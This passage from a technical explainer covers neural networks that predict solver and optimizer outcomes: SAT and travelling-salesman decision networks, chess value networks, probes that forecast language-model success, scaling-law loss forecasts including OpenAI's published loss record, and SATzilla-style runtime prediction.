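Random formulas rarely have this much symmetry. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) finds that the literals in random formulas quickly become distinguishable, but notes that industrial formulas have a very different structure. Researchers often train on random formulas because they are easy to generate, so good results may not carry over to industrial ones.

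### Deciding whether a short enough route exists

In *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems* (2018), Prates, Avelar and colleagues applied the same approach to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of points. They placed 20 to 40 points at random in a square and computed the length of the shortest tour with a conventional solver. They trained the network on two questions per map, whether a tour exists within a length limit 2% above the optimum (yes) and whether one exists within a limit 2% below it (no). The network passes messages between the points and the connections joining them for 32 rounds, then outputs a probability that the answer is yes.

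It answered 80% of the questions about new maps correctly. The accuracy for other limits follows a simple pattern. Suppose the network estimates the length of the shortest round with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2.4%, and answers "yes" if the estimate is below the limit. We would then expect almost exactly the accuracy that Prates and colleagues report:

| Limit above or below the optimum | Reported accuracy | Accuracy expected from such an estimate |
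| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 66% | 66% |
| 2% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

This doesn't prove that the network works this way, but it shows that we can explain its answers without assuming that it searches for routes internally.

Prates and colleagues also used binary search to estimate the length of the shortest round, varying the limit until the predicted probability was near 50%. They first had to train the network briefly on much higher limits, because its predictions had become uncertain even when a round within the limit obviously existed. After about nine predictions per map, the estimate was within 1.5% of the optimum on average.

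The experiment compared the network with two methods that build routes. The nearest-customer rule produced routes that were 20.2% too long on average. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a route and gradually accepts fewer that lengthen it, produced routes that were 6.7% too long. But building a route is harder than predicting its length, so a fairer comparison would be with a simple formula that estimates the length from the number of points and their spacing.

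The network's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of map. For limits 2% from the optimum, it fell to chance (50%) on maps with about 75 points. When the distances between points were independent random numbers, the network did no better than chance even for limits 10% from the optimum. On nine standard test maps, its estimates ranged from 27% too low to 6% too high.

Prates and colleagues did not extract a route from the network, though they hoped that different training data would make this possible. The reduction that raises the length of one road at a time would probably fail too. In a route with 30 stops, each leg averages about 3% of the total length, and avoiding one often lengthens the route by less than that, so an error of 1.5% could easily hide the change. Raising a road's length also produces a map unlike any in the training data, because its distances no longer fit points in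 a plane.

### Choosing chess moves by their predicted value

A network that predicts values can choose chess moves quite well. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected positions from 10 million games and had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, giving 15.3 billion training examples. Each label was one of 128 ranges of winning chances, or 7 bits.

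To play, the program uses the network to estimate the value of each legal move, usually about 30, and chooses the highest without looking further ahead. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that had produced the labels. Memorization can't explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

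Ruoss and colleagues also compared three training targets using a smaller network. The ratings are relative to the network that learned to name Stockfish's best move:

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| value of a move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| value of a position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

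A million games contain about 30 times as many moves to evaluate as positions. With 40 million examples for each target, the two value networks were about equally strong. A lead of 250 points corresponds to scoring about 81% against the weaker player, so learning values and deriving moves from them worked better than learning the best moves directly.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that naming only the best move leaves out information about the alternatives. The value networks also had an advantage during play, because the program ran them about 30 times per turn and the best-move network only once. The position-value network evaluated the position that each move would lead to, so the rules of chess provided one step of look-ahead.

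Coarser labels made little difference. A network trained with 16 ranges of winning chances solved 83.0% of the puzzles, compared with 83.7% for 256 ranges. But the network outputs a probability for every range, and the program averages over them to get a much finer value. NeuroSAT's confidence and the route network's probabilities also contain more information than a yes or no. The limit on what a few bits can contribute to a search applies only if we round the output before using it.

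Rounding did cause trouble in positions that were nearly won. When several moves all fell into the highest range, the program sometimes switched between winning plans and made no progress. In one game it chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both Stockfish and the network gave all five a win percentage above 99%.

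Strong play doesn't show that the network searches internally. Stockfish searched through future moves to produce the labels, and the network might have learned to approximate its results from patterns on the board. In tests with a fixed number of parameters, networks with 8 or 16 layers did much better than those with 2 or 4, but this is only indirect evidence that they compute something step by step.

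*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) provides more direct evidence for a different network, Leela Chess Zero, in puzzles with a single best line of play. It uses activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another position and measures how the output changes. Replacing the activity for squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the first move. So the network uses information about future moves, at least in some positions. But Leela learns to predict moves as well as values, so we can't tell from this whether learning values alone would have been enough.

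A network can also compute a good move and then not choose it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the correct move appears partway through a chess network, but the final layers replace it with another. It repeats the patching tests and attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

### Predicting whether a language model will succeed

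We can also predict whether a language model will solve a problem before it writes any of its answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded models' internal activity just after the models had read a question, and trained linear probes on it to predict whether the answer would be correct. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of that activity, so it can't carry out a search of its own.

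The experiments covered three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions, and predicted success better than the models' own statements of confidence. When models replied "I don't know", their probe scores tended to be low. This suggests that the probes measure activity related to the models' confidence, but only changing that activity and observing the replies could show whether it affects what the models say.

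*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies the method to programming tasks, where success means that the model's first attempt passes a set of tests. The probe achieved an AUC of 0.881, so given one task the model solves and one it fails, it scores the solved task higher about 88% of the time. A predictor based only on the length of the task description achieved 0.657. The probe's inputs were adjusted to remove any linear effect of length, but the probe could still rely on other signs of difficulty, such as the topic.

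Prediction seems to be harder when the model reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks that read the same activity. For ordinary answers, the two did about equally well. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, the linear probe's AUC for predicting whether the majority of five answers would be correct was 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the small network. The study attributes this gap to the information being present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Success may also depend partly on reasoning steps that the model hasn't yet carried out.

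These probes take little compute, but the model itself has to process the problem first, so they don't show that a small independent predictor could do as well. They also predict only what one particular model will achieve, so a low score on a programming task could mean that no program meets the requirements, or that one exists and the model is unlikely to find it.

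## Forecasts of solvers and training runs in practice

AI companies forecast the loss of a large training run before they pay for the run. Software for satisfiability and integer programming forecasts how long each of several solvers would take, then runs the one with the shortest predicted time. Both kinds of forecast come from fitting a fairly simple formula to the results of earlier runs.

### Fitting a curve to small training runs

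The loss of a language model, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, we compute it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69.

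A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as training grows. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the loss as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation spent. For computation C, a common form is

L(C) = c + a·C^(−b).

No amount of computation can bring the loss L below the constant c, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss, L − c, shrinks by the same factor whenever C grows tenfold, so it forms a straight line when plotted against C on logarithmic axes.

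Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and end with losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.24, which is 0.6 times as much. If each further drop is 0.6 times the one before, the remaining drops add up to 0.36, so the loss approaches 2.00. The forecast for a run of a million units is 2 + 0.6^6, or about 2.047. The three small runs together use about 0.01% as much computation as the large one.

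A forecast this far beyond the measured runs is sensitive to small errors. If the third run had ended at 2.37 instead of 2.36, the same calculation would give a floor of 2.059 and a forecast of 2.093. That change of 0.01 moves the forecast by more than 0.04, so forecasters fit the curve to many runs instead of just three.

The curve also applies only to runs that follow the same recipe. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations for a model with N parameters and D tokens of data, so the same amount of computation can train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws that favoured very large models. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that such models were trained on far too little data. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same computation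 and about four times as much text. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement with Kaplan's results to the earlier runs' learning-rate schedule, which didn't match the length of training.

Training recipes still differ a lot in how much computation they need to reach a given loss. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that one of the start-up's models reached a loss of 0.202 bits per byte on private code, matching the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 1/48 of the computation. Measuring loss per byte allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Anyone who had put Magic's compute budget into a loss curve for DeepSeek's recipe would have forecast a higher loss.

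Comparing training recipes in small runs can also mislead, because some improvements yield large gains only at scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Such a model might save 10% of the computation at 10^20 operations but be four times as efficient at 10^25. A forecaster who assumed the small advantage stayed constant would underestimate the large run's effective computation by a factor of 3.6.

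### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor, like the one above, to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run. GPT-4's final loss, measured on OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data, fell almost exactly on the curve.

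OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

Another task that went against the trend was "hindsight neglect", in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, when the outcome happened to point the other way. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse than the smaller ones, so extending the trend would have meant a still lower score for GPT-4, but it got nearly everything right.

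The loss forecast is a single number, whereas the result of the run is an enormous list of weights. Training runs that start almost identically can end at different weights with similar performance, so the forecast doesn't determine which weights the run will produce. The curve has only three constants and doesn't simulate the large run. But OpenAI got those constants by running the same kind of optimizer on a smaller scale, so the forecast still depended on earlier optimization.

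### The break in OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' losses for the first time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes the loss as a common measure of progress on which developers could base shared safety standards. The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained on text but have not gone through the later stages of training. Losses fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token rises from 37% to more than 45%.

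Most of the recent fall in loss came suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on the same held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the first line in February would have predicted a drop of less than 0.02 by November. The second line gives a drop of about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

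A fixed recipe with steadily growing computation can't produce this. If computation grows by the same factor every year, each year's drop under a scaling law is smaller than the last, as in the example with 0.40 and 0.24. So either computation grew faster than before or the recipe improved, unless the measurement is flawed. OpenAI's chart plots the loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training computation, which would help tell the first two explanations apart.

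gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, objects that METR's analysis leaves out an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved those problems in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and also use computing capacity that had been waiting for a successful recipe. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but considers it the hypothesis to beat. The flat stretch fits the story: Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If gw is right, part of the steep slope is a one-off, and extending it could be as wrong as extending the flat one was.

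The measurement is also open to some doubt. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces raises the loss per token because each piece is harder to predict. This could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't cause the fall after February unless the tokenizer changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact. The blog expresses doubt about this, though it notes that OpenAI's set of test code is small.

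Changes in data can affect training as much as changes in network design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small runs of up to 10^19 operations. Because the training texts differed, they couldn't fairly compare losses on a fixed text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest size, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Forecasting next year's loss therefore requires predicting what text developers will have as well as how they will train.

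None of this contradicts the GPT-4 forecast, which concerned a run whose recipe OpenAI had already chosen. A trend over calendar years covers recipes that nobody has invented yet, so extending it means forecasting the work of researchers, which may speed up. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. In that case, even a long, smooth trend would predict the next model poorly, though a few small runs with the new recipe could still predict it well.

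### From loss to task performance

Most people care about what a model can do, and its loss is only an indirect guide to that. One approach first forecasts the model's loss on a task's text, then uses that loss to forecast its accuracy. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2025) fitted both steps to small models trained with about 1% of the target models' computation. On four multiple-choice tests, they forecast the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within two percentage points.

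That seems better than usual. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on such forecasts and found that task performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely.

Later stages of training also make forecasting harder. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have predicted that gap. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for successful answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who worked on the scaling laws of 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model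 will be after pretraining. But that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

Researchers can also extrapolate capability scores directly, without first predicting the loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well different curves predict scores they weren't fitted to. On three of four measures, separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, arrived at about the same time as heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the new trend has several possible causes. On the fourth measure, built from a programming test called WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under these limits. A forecaster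 would have needed to know in advance which tests the change in training would affect.

The floor is also unknown, which Pachocki himself lists among the measure's weaknesses, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The same drop in loss could therefore mean quite different amounts of progress. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 13% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, but 40% if it is 0.70. Stanciuc links successive drops to fluent conversation, expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems, but only in hindsight. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the chart came out, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

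In contrived cases, a very capable model can have the worst possible loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine one that never writes the letter Z. It gives probability zero to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, although it could do nearly all the work of an unrestricted model.

### Predicting how long a solver will take

Solvers for satisfiability have a longer record of forecasts than language models do. Two solvers that are about equally good on average can differ enormously on a single formula, with one finishing in seconds and the other running for days. SATzilla, which Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown developed at the University of British Columbia in the 2000s, takes advantage of this:

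1. It computes a few dozen numbers, called features, that describe the formula.
2. For each solver in its collection, it puts the features into a formula fitted to that solver's past running times and gets a predicted time.
3. It runs the solver with the lowest prediction.

Some features are simple counts, such as the number of clauses per variable or the share of literals that are negated. Others describe how the variables and clauses are connected, or come from the linear program we get by allowing fractional values. Still others come from running search procedures briefly and recording, for example, how many clauses a local search satisfies before it gets stuck. As with GPT-4, part of the information comes from a small amount of real optimization.

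SATzilla won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. It can choose the right solver even when its runtime predictions are imprecise. If one solver takes 10 seconds and another 1,000, it still picks the faster one when the first prediction is three times too high and the second three times too low.

In 2014 Hutter, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown compared methods for predicting the running time of 11 algorithms on 35 collections of satisfiability, integer-programming and travelling salesman problems. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best overall. Their predictions for the solver MiniSat on a mix of competition formulas were typically off by a factor of about three. For the commercial solver CPLEX, the typical error was a factor of more than four on a varied mix of integer programs, but a few percent on one collection of very similar programs.

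One of the older regression methods multiplied features together, and on the same varied mix its predictions for a few unusual programs were wrong by so many orders of magnitude that they ruined its average accuracy. Random forests can't make such extreme predictions, because they only average running times from the training data. For the same reason, they always underestimate the running time of an instance much harder than any in that data.

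Even complete knowledge of an instance isn't always enough to predict how long a solver will take. In the 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues showed that a solver that makes random choices can take seconds on one attempt and hours on the next attempt at the same instance. In such cases, we can predict at most the distribution of running times.

Some forecasts for integer programs are made while the solver is running. The standard method, branch and bound, splits a problem into smaller ones and drops those that provably can't contain a better solution than the best one found so far. The number of subproblems largely determines the running time. Gregor Hendel, Daniel Anderson, Pierre Le Bodic and Marc Pfetsch proved that no polynomial-time method can always estimate this number within a factor of 2 unless P = NP. They then trained a random forest on measures of the solver's progress.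 On new instances from public collections, its estimates were within a factor of 3 on average, even early in the search. On collections of similar problems, the factor was about 2. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the worst case.

More recent work has mostly improved the features. Hadar Shavit and Hoos rewrote SATzilla's feature program in 2024 to handle larger formulas, which lowered the error of running-time predictions by up to 26% on formulas from recent competitions. GraSS, also from 2024, chooses solvers with a graph network that takes as input both the formula itself and features designed by experts. But Ziang Chen and colleagues found pairs of integer programs, one with a solution and one without, that no standard graph network can tell apart. NeuroSAT couldn't distinguish one ring of six variables from two rings of three for the same reason.

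### Forecasts for modified problems

Features can also help predict whether a solution exists. In 2012 Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown used them to predict whether random 3-SAT formulas near the satisfiability threshold were satisfiable. Their predictions were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the accuracy didn't decline as the formulas grew. A decision tree with only two features did almost as well.

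These predictions are less accurate than NeuroSAT's, so they would be even less useful for building an assignment one variable at a time. A prediction of the running time doesn't answer the yes/no question, since a solver can take an hour either to find an assignment or to prove that there is none.

For a training run, the corresponding questions would be about single weights, such as "What will the final loss be if we hold this weight at zero?" A scaling law can't distinguish one weight from another, because its inputs are the amount of computation, the number of parameters and the amount of data. With a billion parameters, the answer would also be the same to many decimal places whichever weight we chose. Small runs wouldn't help either, because a smaller network has no corresponding weight. We could retrain the full-sized network with the weight held at zero, but that would be running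 the optimizer rather than forecasting its result, and random differences between runs could easily be larger than the effect of one weight.
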